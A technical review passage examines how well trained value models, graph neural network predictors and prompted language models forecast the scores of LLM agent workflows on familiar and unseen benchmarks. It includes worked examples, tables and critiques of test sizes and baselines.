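The value of a_UCB is large for designs whose estimated score is high or very uncertain, and a_LCB is large for designs whose estimated score is low or very uncertain. The constant κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. Half of each batch of q designs (rounded up) are those with the highest a_UCB, and the rest are those with the highest a_LCB.

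The following table applies the formulas to five invented designs, with κ = 1.

| Design | μ | σ | a_UCB | a_LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| G | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| H | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| J | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.59 | −0.31 |
| K | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.35 |

A batch of two would consist of G and J. F has a higher estimated score than G, but its estimate is already fairly certain, so running it would add less information. J is chosen over K for the same reason. A batch of four would add F and K. H would still be left out because its estimated score is average and has little uncertainty. If κ were very large, both formulas would favour the same uncertain designs, regardless of their estimated scores.

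Ordinary Bayesian optimization searches for the best design, so it would use only the first formula, and most of its labels would come from good agents. A predictor trained on those labels would see few failures and might give high scores to almost everything, even though its main use in a search is to reject weak candidates. Large score differences are also easier to learn from. If repeated runs of an agent differ by a point or two, a two-point gap between designs may be noise, but a 40-point gap clearly reflects the designs.

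The drawback is that about half of the second-stage labels go to agents that nobody would want to use, while designs near the middle get few labels. It is also unclear how much this way of choosing training data helps, because the ablations that Li and colleagues describe do not compare it with a random selection of the same size. Those ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time, concern stages of the search.

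A Gaussian process with this kernel also can't measure how similar two different components are, which is why it is used only to select the training data. The Hamming distance treats any two different memory components as equally different, even if one is a slightly reworded copy of the other, so a newly written component counts as just another mismatch. A language model can read the prompts and code, so it can in principle recognize that a new component resembles an old one.

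### Training the value model

Li and colleagues continue sampling until they have 220 labelled examples, then randomly split them into 176 for training, 22 for validation (checking the model during development) and 22 for testing.

The value model is a pretrained language model with about 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained two versions, one based on Mistral-7B and one on Qwen2.5-7B, on a server with three A100 graphics processors. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. Often only the adapters change during training, which reduces the risk of overfitting a small dataset, but Li and colleagues describe fine-tuning the entire model.

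Training minimizes the mean squared error between the predicted and measured scores. This loss suits noisy labels, because the prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is the agent's expected score. But it does not directly train the model to rank agents correctly, which matters most in a search.

### Accuracy on familiar benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared the two trained models with several alternatives. "With examples" means the prompt included agents with known scores, as in AgentSquare.

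| Predictor | R² | Spearman correlation | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.055 |
| Trained Mistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.053 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.118 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | −1.17 | 0.06 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | −1.64 | −0.08 | 0.237 |
| "Vanilla" supervised model | −4.06 | 0.25 | 0.359 |

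The correlations are easier to interpret as the chance of ranking two randomly chosen agents correctly. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.90 means that about 86% of pairs are ranked correctly, 0.77 means about 78%, and 0.06 means about 52%, which is barely better than guessing.

Without examples, GPT-4o could barely rank the designs, so what it had learned about agents from its training data did not help it predict these scores. Adding scored examples to the prompt improved the results greatly, and training on the labels improved them again. The gain from training may partly come from having more labels, because the trained models learned from 176 examples, if 220 is the total, and few-shot prompts usually contain far fewer.

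The "vanilla" model is not a useful baseline. A model trained to minimize squared error should at least learn to predict the average score, which would give an R² near 0. The vanilla model's R² of −4.06 suggests that its training went wrong or that it was poorly suited to the task.

The comparison omits two baselines that would have been more informative. One is the Gaussian process, which already produces an estimate for every design from the identities of its components. The other is a simple sum of one effect per component. Without at least one of them, the comparison can't show whether the language model benefits from reading the prompts and code or would do just as well with a list of component names.

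Noise in the labels probably accounts for little of the remaining error. In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, the variation reported over three runs was almost always below 0.016. The trained models' typical error (the square root of the MSE) was about 0.075. If the labels were as stable as the main results, a better predictor could have had a much lower error.

### How large was the test?

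The number of test cases in the 8:1:1 split is uncertain because the dataset could have 220 labels in total or 220 for each benchmark. Li and colleagues write of "a total of 220 labeled samples", which most naturally means 220 for all benchmarks together. But they also plot accuracy on one benchmark, M3ToolEval, against the number of labels the model receives from it, and the plot extends to 220 labels. The plot also includes a line for the "oracle", a model trained on the full dataset. This suggests 220 labels for each benchmark.

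If 220 is the total number of labels and they are spread evenly over the seven benchmarks, each benchmark has about 31, with only three in the test set. If the pools were as large as AgentSquare's, 31 labels would be too few for a separate covering array on each benchmark. If there are 220 labels per benchmark, the total is 1,540, with 154 for testing. The paper reports accuracy for "all benchmarks" but does not give the number of test cases from each one.

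The difference between the two readings affects which conclusions the results can support. The table below gives a 95% interval for each correlation under both readings, calculated with Fisher's approximation.

| Predictor | Spearman correlation | Interval with 22 test cases | Interval with 154 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 0.90 | 0.77 to 0.96 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.90 | 0.69 to 0.82 |
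| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.06 | −0.38 to 0.48 | −0.10 to 0.21 |

Twenty-two cases are enough to show that the trained model ranks designs far better than GPT-4o does without examples, but not how much better it is than GPT-4o with examples, because the intervals for those two predictors overlap considerably. Both scored the same designs, so a paired comparison of their errors might show the size of the difference, but the summary figures do not allow one. With 154 cases, the trained model's advantage would be fairly clear.

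The test set of 22 cases is also too small to show which of the two trained models is better. The Qwen version has the higher R² and the Mistral version has the lower MAE, but both differences are small, and a single bad prediction would change the comparison. The Qwen version's squared errors add up to about 0.12. If one nearly correct prediction had instead been wrong by 0.25, the total would have risen by about 0.06, and R² would have fallen from 0.83 to about 0.74.

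Cross-validation would have given a more reliable result from the same labels. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into ten parts and train the model ten times, each time holding back a different part for testing, so every labelled design is tested once. The only extra work is the additional training, which takes little compute for a dataset of this size.

### What the accuracy figures apply to

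All the benchmarks in this test also appeared in the training data. Because the split was random, the test designs mostly recombined workflows and components that the model had seen during training. The results therefore support the fairly narrow claim that a trained language model can predict how known parts will perform together on a known benchmark.

The sampling method probably made R² higher than it would be in a search. The test designs came from the same collection as the training designs, which was built to include very good and very bad agents. Since R² = 1 − MSE / variance, the published figures for the Qwen version give the test designs' scores a variance of 0.0054 / (1 − 0.8275) = 0.031, or a standard deviation of 0.18. By comparison, all the scores that Li and colleagues report for 15 agents on seven benchmarks have a standard deviation of about 0.11.

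Candidates in a search are often variants of the same parent, and their scores may be much closer together. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the model made errors of the same size as before, R² would be 1 − 0.0054 / 0.0025, or about −1.2. The model might still rank the candidates better than this suggests, because it may make the same error on similar designs.

Pooling several benchmarks is probably a smaller problem here, because the average score of the 15 reported agents ranges only from 0.40 to 0.55 across benchmarks. If the test designs followed the same pattern, differences between benchmarks would explain only about a tenth of the variation in their scores, so most of an R² of 0.8 would have to come from distinguishing between designs on the same benchmark.

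Newly written components are a more serious concern. Shang and colleagues thought it unsuitable to predict scores for agents that contained them, but AgentSwift does so. At one stage of its search, a language model writes a new workflow or component, and the value model ranks the resulting agents before any have been run. The value model may be able to make a reasonable estimate from the new code, but the test on recombined parts does not measure how accurate such estimates are.

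## How do graph-based predictors read a workflow?

AgentSwift's value model takes an agent's design as text. Graph-based predictors take the workflow as a graph and process it with a graph neural network, a fairly small model that passes information along the graph's connections. Zhang and colleagues proposed this approach and built FLORA-Bench to test it. Two later predictors, Agentic Predictor and GLOW, use other descriptions of the workflow alongside the graph.

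As in AgentSwift, the nodes are model calls and the edges carry outputs between them. If T is the task instruction, p_i the prompt of call i and M the language model, then

X_i = {T} ∪ {y_j : there is an edge from j to i}

y_i = M(X_i, p_i)

Here X_i is everything call i receives and y_i is its output.

G-Designer produces such graphs directly. AFlow writes its workflows as Python code, so Zhang and colleagues parse the code and draw an edge wherever the output of one call becomes the input of another. This conversion loses some information. If the code revises an answer only when a test fails, the graph can show the revision step but not the condition. The graph also leaves out the language model and its temperature, both of which AgentSwift includes in its nodes.

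A trained graph-based predictor applies to the model that produced its labels. Zhang and colleagues ran some of the coding workflows with four models and trained new predictors for each. Accuracy was between 81% and 93%. This shows that the method works for several models if retrained, but not that a predictor trained on one model's results would work for another.

### A three-call example

Suppose a workflow has one call that solves the problem, one that reviews the solution, and one that reads both and writes the final answer. The edges run from the solver to the reviewer, and from both to the final call. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, or vector, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. This example uses vectors of two invented numbers, while Trirat and colleagues use vectors of 384 numbers.

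In a round of message passing, each node combines its own vector with those of the nodes that feed into it. In this example, each node adds half the mean of the incoming vectors to its own vector.

| Call | Prompt vector | Mean of incoming vectors | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve | (1.0, 0.0) | none | (1.0, 0.0) |
| Review | (0.2, 0.8) | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.7, 0.8) |
| Final answer | (0.4, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.7) |

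Pooling then reduces the graph to a single vector. Averaging the three new vectors gives (0.80, 0.50). This vector depends on the connections as well as the prompts. If the reviewer ran before the solver, the same three prompts would give (0.67, 0.63).

The predictor then joins the workflow's vector to a vector for the task, say (0.3, 0.6), to make (0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.60). A final layer turns these four numbers into a probability that the workflow will succeed on the task. With weights of 1, 2, −1 and −1.5, the weighted sum is 0.80 + 1.00 − 0.30 − 0.90 = 0.60, and the logistic function converts this to 1 / (1 + e^−0.6) = 0.65, so the predictor predicts success. During training, the predictor compares its predictions with the labels and adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

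A single weighted sum would rank the workflows the same way on every item, because the task vector would raise or lower every workflow's sum by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues instead use a small neural network for the last step, which can learn that a review helps on one kind of item and not on another. They also use two rounds of message passing, so a prompt can influence nodes up to two edges away before pooling, in workflows that average about six nodes.

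### Building FLORA-Bench

Zhang and colleagues ran G-Designer and AFlow on five datasets and extracted the workflows the two systems generated along the way. They tried a sample of these workflows on every item and discarded items that were too easy or too hard. They summarize the limits as 10% and 90%, but in their detailed figures only HumanEval has exactly these limits.

| Dataset | Type of item | Original items | Success rates kept | Items kept |
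|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Programming | 161 | 10–90% | 31 |
| MBPP | Programming | 427 | 20–80% | 202 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 1,319 | 30–90% | 404 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 605 | 20–80% | 178 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | over 14,000 | 25–75% | 2,400 |

The labels come from running the workflows three times with GPT-4o-mini. Unit tests were used to check code, and reference answers were used for the other datasets. At about six calls per workflow, running every workflow-task pair three times would take roughly 10 million model calls.

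FLORA-Bench's six subsets contain 580,265 pairs in total, which Zhang and colleagues round to 600,000. MMLU questions account for 91% of the pairs. None of the five datasets requires an agent to act over many steps in a changing environment, as ALFWorld does, so FLORA-Bench mainly tests predictions about short workflows that answer self-contained questions.

There are far fewer distinct workflows than pairs, with only 30 to 42 workflows in each AFlow subset. The 72,000 AFlow pairs for MMLU come from 30 workflows with 2,400 questions each, so they contain a lot of information about the questions but only 30 examples of how a design affects success. The random split almost certainly puts all 30 workflows in the training data as well.

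The published counts also differ. Both papers report 4,059 pairs of workflows and items for AFlow's mathematics workflows. This matches the 41 workflows and 99 items that Guan and colleagues list, but Zhang and colleagues list 42 workflows and 782 items, which would make 32,844 pairs if every workflow ran on every item. For coding workflows from G-Designer, Zhang and colleagues list 739 workflows, while Guan and colleagues list 1,026.

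### Accuracy on familiar tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested five graph neural networks, which differ mainly in how they combine the incoming vectors. Over the six subsets, accuracy averaged 0.78 and utility averaged 0.72. Every subset counts equally in these averages, although the largest has over 100 times as many pairs as the smallest.

Judging the accuracy requires the share of successes, which comes from a later paper on graphs of agent runs, *GRADE* (2026). It includes a small experiment on up to 4,000 FLORA-Bench pairs for each combination of dataset and generating system. Failure rates ranged from 29% to 56%. The table below shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome for each dataset, calculated from these rates. The coding subsets contain two datasets, so their entries are ranges.

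| Subset | Share of successes | Constant guess | Graph networks, accuracy | Graph networks, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, G-Designer | HumanEval 63%, MBPP 48% | 52–63% | 84.4% | 0.79 |
| Coding, AFlow | HumanEval 44%, MBPP 71% | 56–71% | 83.0% | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, G-Designer | MATH 48% | 52% | 63.8% | 0.65 |
| Mathematics, AFlow | GSM8K 66% | 66% | 79.8% | 0.72 |
| MMLU, G-Designer | 62% | 62% | 72.2% | 0.60 |
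| MMLU, AFlow | 47% | 53% | 85.8% | 0.89 |

Always guessing the same outcome would be right 57% to 61% of the time on average, so the graph networks' 78% accuracy is an improvement of about 17 to 21 points. Their accuracy on mathematics is 16 points higher for AFlow workflows than for G-Designer workflows, but most of that gap disappears after subtracting the accuracy of constant guessing. The gap may also have little to do with the workflows, because the sampled items came from different datasets, GSM8K for AFlow and MATH for G-Designer. The improvement over guessing is smallest on MMLU with G-Designer workflows.

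The workflows in the two subsets with low accuracy, mathematics and MMLU with G-Designer, use only four and five different prompts respectively. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may lower accuracy by worsening over-smoothing, in which message passing makes the nodes' vectors too similar to tell apart.

The rule from the three-call example shows how this could happen. Suppose all three calls have the same prompt vector, p. After one round, any node with incoming edges has the vector p + 0.5p = 1.5p, however many edges it has. The example workflow and a simple chain of three calls both pool to 1.33p, so the predictor cannot distinguish them. A second round separates them only slightly, to 1.71p and 1.75p.

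The structure of these workflows may also have little effect on success, so that no predictor could learn much from it. An experiment in *GRADE* suggests this. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict failure from the number of nodes and edges, then added measures of the graph's shape, such as its depth. For G-Designer workflows, AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52 on all four datasets, with or without the shape measures. Better ways of reading the graph have not helped much either. GLOW uses a language model trained to interpret the connections between calls, but reaches only 64.4% and 73.8% on the two weak subsets.

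For AFlow workflows, the same regression reached an AUC of 0.62 to 0.74 with the shape measures, without using the prompts or the items. This may reflect a real effect of size, because Zhang and colleagues found that success rates rose as workflows grew from two to five nodes and then levelled off. But with so few workflows, the regression may also be using node and edge counts to identify individual workflows. The shape measures clearly improved on simple counts for only two of the four AFlow datasets.

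### What the graph adds

Zhang and colleagues also tested a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that processes the workflow's text without message passing. Trirat and colleagues ran it on all six subsets. Its average accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 78.4% for the best graph network, but their utility was almost the same (0.725 and 0.723). Using the graph therefore improved predictions of individual outcomes but not the ranking of workflows.

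Utility is also less informative here than it seems, because the random split gives each workflow different test items. Suppose two equally good workflows each solve 90% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. A workflow tested on three easy items and one hard one has an expected score of 0.75, while one tested on one easy item and three hard ones has an expected score of 0.45. A predictor based only on item difficulty would rank the first workflow higher, and the test would probably count this as correct.

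This effect should be strong for coding with G-Designer, where each workflow has only about four test items, and weak for MMLU, where each has about 240. Item difficulty may therefore account for much of the 0.79 utility for coding. Utility on MMLU with G-Designer workflows was 0.60, which is modest if chance is about 0.50, as it is under Guan and colleagues' formula. Ranking all the workflows on the same test items would remove the problem.

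### Agentic Predictor: graph, code and prompts

Trirat and colleagues designed Agentic Predictor to use information that a single graph leaves out. It has three views of each workflow:

- The graph view has three copies of the graph with the same edges. The nodes carry prompts in one copy, the code of each call in another, and the type of operation in the third. The network learns how much weight to give each copy at each node, then pools the nodes into one vector.
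- The code view is a vector for the complete program, which can include conditions and loops that the graph omits.
- The prompt view is a vector for all the workflow's instructions taken together.

A small neural network combines the three vectors into one. The predictor joins the result to a vector for the task and estimates the probability of success, as in the simpler design.

Average accuracy on the six subsets was 79.97%, against 78.36% for the best of seven alternatives, and utility was 0.763, against 0.735. The largest gain was for AFlow's mathematics workflows, and the smallest gain in accuracy was 0.09 points, for G-Designer's coding workflows. On MMLU with AFlow workflows, a plain graph network had slightly higher utility.

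To find out what each view contributes, Trirat and colleagues removed views and tested the remaining ones on the AFlow subsets.

| Views used | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 83.5% | 0.788 |
| Code | 80.3% | 0.786 |
| Prompts | 74.8% | 0.699 |
| Graph and code | 82.2% | 0.768 |
| Graph and prompts | 75.9% | 0.710 |
| Code and prompts | 70.8% | 0.657 |
| All three | 84.4% | 0.819 |

Trirat and colleagues conclude that the views complement one another because the full version performs best, but the results for pairs of views make this less convincing. Every pair was less accurate than the better of its two members alone, and adding prompts to the graph lowered accuracy by nearly eight points. A network can in principle learn to ignore an unhelpful input, so such large drops suggest problems with training, perhaps overfitting to the small number of workflows. The graph view alone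 comes within a point of the full version's accuracy.

The advantage also depends on the type of graph network inside the predictor. The main results use a graph convolutional network (GCN), which combines neighbouring vectors with fixed weights. With a graph attention network (GAT), which learns the weights, Agentic Predictor's utility on the AFlow subsets fell from 0.819 to 0.758. A GAT without the extra views scored higher, averaging 0.775 on the same subsets.

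### Pretraining and small numbers of labels

Unlabelled workflows are much easier to generate than labelled ones, so Trirat and colleagues built a second version, Agentic Predictor+, which first trains its encoders on unlabelled workflows. The encoders are trained to reconstruct the original graph, code and prompt vectors from the encoded ones, and to match different views of the same workflow (a contrastive objective).

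For the contrastive objective, suppose a batch contains three workflows. The graph vector of one has a similarity of 0.9 to its own code vector, and 0.3 and 0.1 to the code vectors of the other two. The loss is

−ln( e^(0.9/τ) / (e^(0.9/τ) + e^(0.3/τ) + e^(0.1/τ)) )

where τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. With τ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Training reduces the loss by making the matching pair more similar and the other pairs less so. No label is needed, because the program already knows which code belongs to which graph.

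When only 10% of the training labels were available, the pretrained version had an average accuracy above 73%, while the other predictors dropped to nearly 70%. That gain is useful, but 10% of the labels is about 46,000 pairs across FLORA-Bench, and only about 325 for AFlow's mathematics workflows. AgentSwift's labels are hard to compare with these because each one requires running an agent on a benchmark, whereas a FLORA-Bench label requires a run on only one item.

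The pretraining data are also less varied than their size suggests. Trirat and colleagues report 232,104 samples, half of all the training pairs, but the pairs repeat only about 1,300 to 1,500 distinct workflows with different items. They excluded the validation and test samples from pretraining, but a random split of pairs puts most workflows on both sides. The gain from pretraining therefore applies to workflows whose design the encoder has probably already seen.

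### GLOW: a language model that can read graphs

Guan and colleagues argue that graph networks miss much of the meaning of prompts, while ordinary language models have trouble following the connections in a workflow. Their predictor, GLOW, combines the two kinds of model.

One approach is to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to answer questions about workflow graphs written as text. The questions cover, for example, which calls feed into a given call, whether one call can reach another, and what order the calls can run in. Before this training, the model answered 65.9% of the test questions correctly, and only 21.5% of those about order. Afterwards, it answered 99.1% correctly overall.

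To predict an outcome, GLOW gives this model a list of the workflow's prompts and edges, asks for a single token to represent the graph, and takes the model's internal vector for that token. A graph network produces a second vector from the same workflow, and a text encoder produces a third for the task. A small transformer, the type of network that language models use, combines the three vectors and estimates the probability of success.

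GLOW also has a contrastive objective, which uses labels. For a given item, it takes two workflows that succeeded, a and b, and one that failed, n. If D is the distance between two workflows' vectors, the loss is

max(0, D(a, b) − D(a, n) + 0.2)

The loss reaches zero when the failed workflow is at least 0.2 farther from a than the other successful one is. If the successful workflow is at distance 0.3 and the failed one at 0.4, the loss is 0.1. GLOW computes a workflow's vectors without using the item. Two workflows may both succeed on one item and have opposite results on the next, so training pulls their vectors together for the first item and pushes them apart for the second. The objective can therefore capture only which workflows tend to succeed on the same items.

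Guan and colleagues ran GLOW and the earlier predictors under the same conditions. Averaging their results over the six subsets gives these figures:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best graph network | 77.2% | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned to predict success | 76.7% | 0.719 |
| Agentic Predictor | 77.9% | 0.727 |
| GLOW | 79.4% | 0.747 |

GLOW was the most accurate predictor on every subset. Its accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 77.9% for Agentic Predictor in the GLOW paper, but Trirat and colleagues reported 79.97% for Agentic Predictor. This two-point difference between papers is larger than either new method's lead over its closest rival, so accuracies can be compared safely only within one paper.

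Removing the graph network lowered GLOW's accuracy by 2.2 points, and removing the language model lowered it by 1.2. Without the graph questions and the graph network's pretraining, accuracy fell by 1.6 points to 77.8%, about the same as Agentic Predictor. GLOW's lead over Agentic Predictor therefore seems to depend on these two training steps. Guan and colleagues drew the graph questions from all 1,497 workflows in FLORA-Bench and set aside 200 only to test the model's answers to those questions. The language model had already been trained on the structure of most of the workflows in the prediction test, though not on their results.

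GLOW is more accurate but slower, taking about 41 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 9 for Agentic Predictor and 3 for a plain GCN on the same hardware. All three take far less time than running the workflow.

All three groups split the pairs at random for these results, so the test tasks also appeared in training. Accuracy is much lower when the domain or the system that generates the workflows changes between training and testing.

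### Prompted language models on the same data

Trirat and colleagues also asked three general-purpose language models to predict success or failure from a description of the workflow and the task, along with five labelled examples. The test used up to 1,000 AFlow pairs from each of the three domains.

| Predictor | Coding | Mathematics | MMLU | Average accuracy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
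| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 67.1% | 59.1% | 62.9% | 0.589 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.5% | 51.6% | 59.2% | 57.1% | 0.591 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.7% | 64.6% | 44.5% | 55.3% | 0.501 |
| Agentic Predictor | 84.4% | 80.1% | 90.4% | 85.0% | 0.814 |

Always making the same prediction would average 58% to 63% accuracy on the AFlow subsets, so even GPT-4.1 was hardly better than a rule that ignores the workflow. In an earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 without task-specific training was 64% accurate on mathematics and 45% on MMLU. Always predicting success would give about 66% and 47%, so the model may have predicted success too often. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

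Prompted models probably predict poorly because they lack training on thousands of labeled outcomes, which five examples cannot replace. Trirat and colleagues suggest instead that these models fail to use the structure of the workflow. However, the fine-tuned Qwen model in the GLOW experiments also received the workflow as text, and it averaged 80.7% on the AFlow subsets despite being small.

Prompting looked much better in AgentSwift's comparison, where GPT-4o with scored examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.77. One reason is that the target was an agent's average score on a benchmark, which a predictor can estimate without identifying the items the agent will solve. On FLORA-Bench, a predictor has to identify which questions are hard for GPT-4o-mini, and the filtering had removed many of the items where this would be obvious.

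The difference in targets can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted models also did badly on utility, which depends on averages over items too. The examples in the prompts probably matter as well. Each example agent in AgentSwift's prompt has a score that summarizes results on many items, and its components may reappear in the agent whose score the model has to predict. A FLORA-Bench example gives only one success or failure on one item, which might be due to the item, the workflow or chance.

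AgentSwift's designs were also easier to rank, because Li and colleagues deliberately looked for both very good and very bad ones. AFlow's workflows come from a search that tries to improve on earlier candidates, so many of them may be similar in quality. The two experiments differ in target, examples, range of designs and models, so they cannot show how much each difference contributed. They do suggest that anyone using a prompted model as a predictor should show it whole-benchmark scores and ask for the same kind of score.

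## How accurate are the predictions on unseen tasks?

A predictor would be most useful on a new benchmark, where nobody has run any agents. However, AgentSwift's value model, Agentic Predictor and GLOW achieved their high accuracy on benchmarks that also supplied their training labels. Researchers have run fewer tests on new benchmarks, domains and items, and the predictions in those tests are usually much less accurate.

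### AgentSwift on M3ToolEval

Li and colleagues tested how well their value model transfers to M3ToolEval. They first trained it without this benchmark, then trained a set of adapter weights on 30 labelled agents from M3ToolEval, so the benchmark was not wholly unseen. The ag
designs were probably also similar to those in the original training data, if Li and colleagues built them from the same pools of components.

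| Predictor | R², familiar benchmarks | R², M3ToolEval | Spearman, familiar benchmarks | Spearman, M3ToolEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained value model | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.48 | −1.18 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | −1.17 | −1.34 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | −1.64 | −4.83 | −0.08 | −0.28 |

An R² of 0.05 means that the predicted scores were hardly closer to the true ones than a constant guess. If the 30 labeled agents were representative, predicting the average of their labels for every other agent would give an R² of about −0.03, almost as good as the value model's.

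R² drops on M3ToolEval mainly because the mean squared error tripled, from 0.0054 to 0.0174. The scores are also less spread out, which lowers R², but this explains only a small part of the drop. The published errors imply a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.18 on the familiar benchmarks. If the errors had stayed as small as they were on those benchmarks, R² would still have been about 0.71.

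The predicted ranking of agents held up better than the predicted scores. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a Spearman correlation of 0.45 means that the value model ranks about 65% of pairs correctly. The corresponding figures are 86% on familiar benchmarks and 59% on M3ToolEval for GPT-4o prompted with examples. The value model's accuracy is enough to discard some weak candidates, but it would often choose the worse of two agents. Shifting and rescaling the predictions would raise R² only to roughly 0.2.

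Part of the drop may occur because M3ToolEval's agents are harder to rank, not because the benchmark is new to the predictor. GPT-4o's correlation also fell, by almost two-thirds, although nobody had trained it to predict scores on the other benchmarks.

Li and colleagues do not state how many M3ToolEval agents they used for testing. If they used 22, the 95% confidence interval for the value model's correlation would run from 0.03 to 0.73, and GPT-4o's from −0.17 to 0.62. If they had 220 labels, 190 would remain after the 30 used for adaptation, and the intervals would be 0.32 to 0.55 for the value model and 0.14 to 0.40 for GPT-4o. In either case, the value model probably ranks agents better than chance, but its lead over GPT-4o is less certain.

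Li and colleagues call the result "strong generalization" and attribute it to the regular structure of their agent descriptions. The comparison supports the weaker claim that a trained model with a few new labels does better than prompting, but not their further claim that it predicts performance accurately. Thirty labels is also a lot, since each search method in their main experiments could run only 60 agents in total.

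### Graph predictors in a new domain

Zhang and colleagues trained each of their graph networks on AFlow workflows for one domain, such as coding, and tested it on AFlow workflows for another, without using any labels from the new domain. Trirat and colleagues later repeated the test with Agentic Predictor. The last column below shows the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome in the test domain, calculated from the failure rates in *GRADE*'s sample.

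| Training domain → test domain | Five graph networks | Agentic Predictor | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding → mathematics | 37–56% | 57.2% | 66% |
| Coding → MMLU | 50–54% | 54.2% | 53% |
| Mathematics → MMLU | 45–50% | 53.9% | 53% |
| Mathematics → coding | 39–65% | 59.9% | 56–71% |
| MMLU → coding | 33–63% | 61.6% | 56–71% |
| MMLU → mathematics | 33–42% | 62.9% | 66% |
| Average | 47% | 58.3% | 58–63% |

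The graph networks averaged 47% accuracy, down from 83% when the training and test data came from the same domain. Agentic Predictor averaged 58.3%, compared with 84.4% on familiar AFlow tasks and 80.0% across all six familiar subsets. It clearly beat the graph networks but was no better than a constant guess. The constant guess has an advantage, because it relies on knowing which outcome is more common in the new domain. In mathematics, where about two-thirds of the pairs succeed, a few dozen runs would usually be enough to learn this.

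Some of the results are far below 50%. For example, two networks trained on MMLU both scored 33.4% on mathematics. In *GRADE*'s sample, 34% of the mathematics pairs were failures, so both networks probably predicted failure every time. Lowering the threshold until they predicted success every time could have doubled their accuracy to 66.6%, but it would not have helped to choose a workflow.

Utility is more informative here because it depends on how a predictor ranks workflows. The graph networks' average utility was between 0.50 and 0.53, close to the chance level of about 0.51 under the formula Guan and colleagues use. Agentic Predictor reached 0.59, which is apparently above chance but well below its 0.82 on familiar AFlow tasks.

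Training on more pairs did not improve transfer to unseen tasks. Agentic Predictor's utility was between 0.60 and 0.63 after training on coding or mathematics, compared with 0.53 and 0.55 after training on MMLU. The MMLU subset has about ten times as many pairs as the coding subset, but they cover only 30 workflows.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing graph networks "fail to generalize across domains", but Trirat and colleagues write that Agentic Predictor "maintains strong performance" on new domains and systems. It does outperform the other predictors there, but it is not accurate enough to replace measuring an agent's score.

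### Graph predictors and a new generating system

Both groups also kept the type of task the same and changed the system that produced the workflows. The accuracies below are averages over coding, mathematics and MMLU.

| Training system → test system | Five graph networks | Agentic Predictor | Agentic Predictor, familiar data | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow → G-Designer | 54–60% | 62.1% | 75.6% | 55–59% |
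| G-Designer → AFlow | 59–61% | 62.9% | 84.4% | 58–63% |

In individual domains, the graph networks' accuracy ranged from 48% to 68%. Agentic Predictor's averages were a few points above the constant guess for G-Designer's workflows, and about level with or slightly above it for AFlow's. Agentic Predictor's utility scores were 0.58 and 0.60.

The MMLU results are the most surprising. The AFlow and G-Designer subsets each contain 2,400 questions. If the questions are the same, a predictor trained on AFlow's results had about 24 labels per question, enough to learn roughly which questions are hard. Yet on G-Designer's workflows, Agentic Predictor was right only 67.5% of the time, while always guessing the same outcome would have been right 62% of the time.

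Different questions may be hard for the two systems, although both subsets use GPT-4o-mini. Or the unfamiliar workflows may have disrupted what the network had learned about the questions. A simple baseline that predicts each outcome from the question's success rate with the other system's workflows could help distinguish these explanations, but neither paper includes one.

Agentic Predictor's accuracy on G-Designer's mathematics workflows was 53.6%, close to the 52% it would get by always guessing the same outcome. This result is harder to interpret because the problems probably changed too, from GSM8K to MATH.

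Guan and colleagues don't report testing GLOW on a new domain or a new system, so its lead over Agentic Predictor may not hold in those cases.

### A microscope with 105 agent configurations

All of these tests use general-purpose benchmarks. Johnson and Abshire (2026), who work at Zeiss, studied agents built only to operate the company's X-ray microscopes. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, they asked whether records of past runs could show which configuration would work best on a new task.

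Each configuration had one, two or three agents and used one of five language models. The configurations also differed in settings such as temperature and how much reference material the agents retrieved from a database. The 53 tests ranged from a single instrument action to long workflows that included setting up the microscope, taking images, analysing them and shutting down safely. A run passed only if it met every check for its test. Depending on the test, these checks covered numerical results, output files, the tools used, and limits on time or model calls.

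Johnson and Abshire used the study's 1,949 recorded runs of 105 configurations to train two predictors of whether a run would pass. One was a logistic regression, and the other was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Both worked from a list of settings, such as the model and the number of agents, and did not use the text of the prompts or code.

Johnson and Abshire tested the predictors on new configurations and on new tests. For new configurations, they held back all runs of some configurations, but the training data still included every test, and the inputs identified which test each run belonged to. For new tests, they held back all runs of some tests and removed the test's identity from the inputs.

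| Predictor | AUC, new configurations on known tests | AUC, new tests |
|---|---|---|
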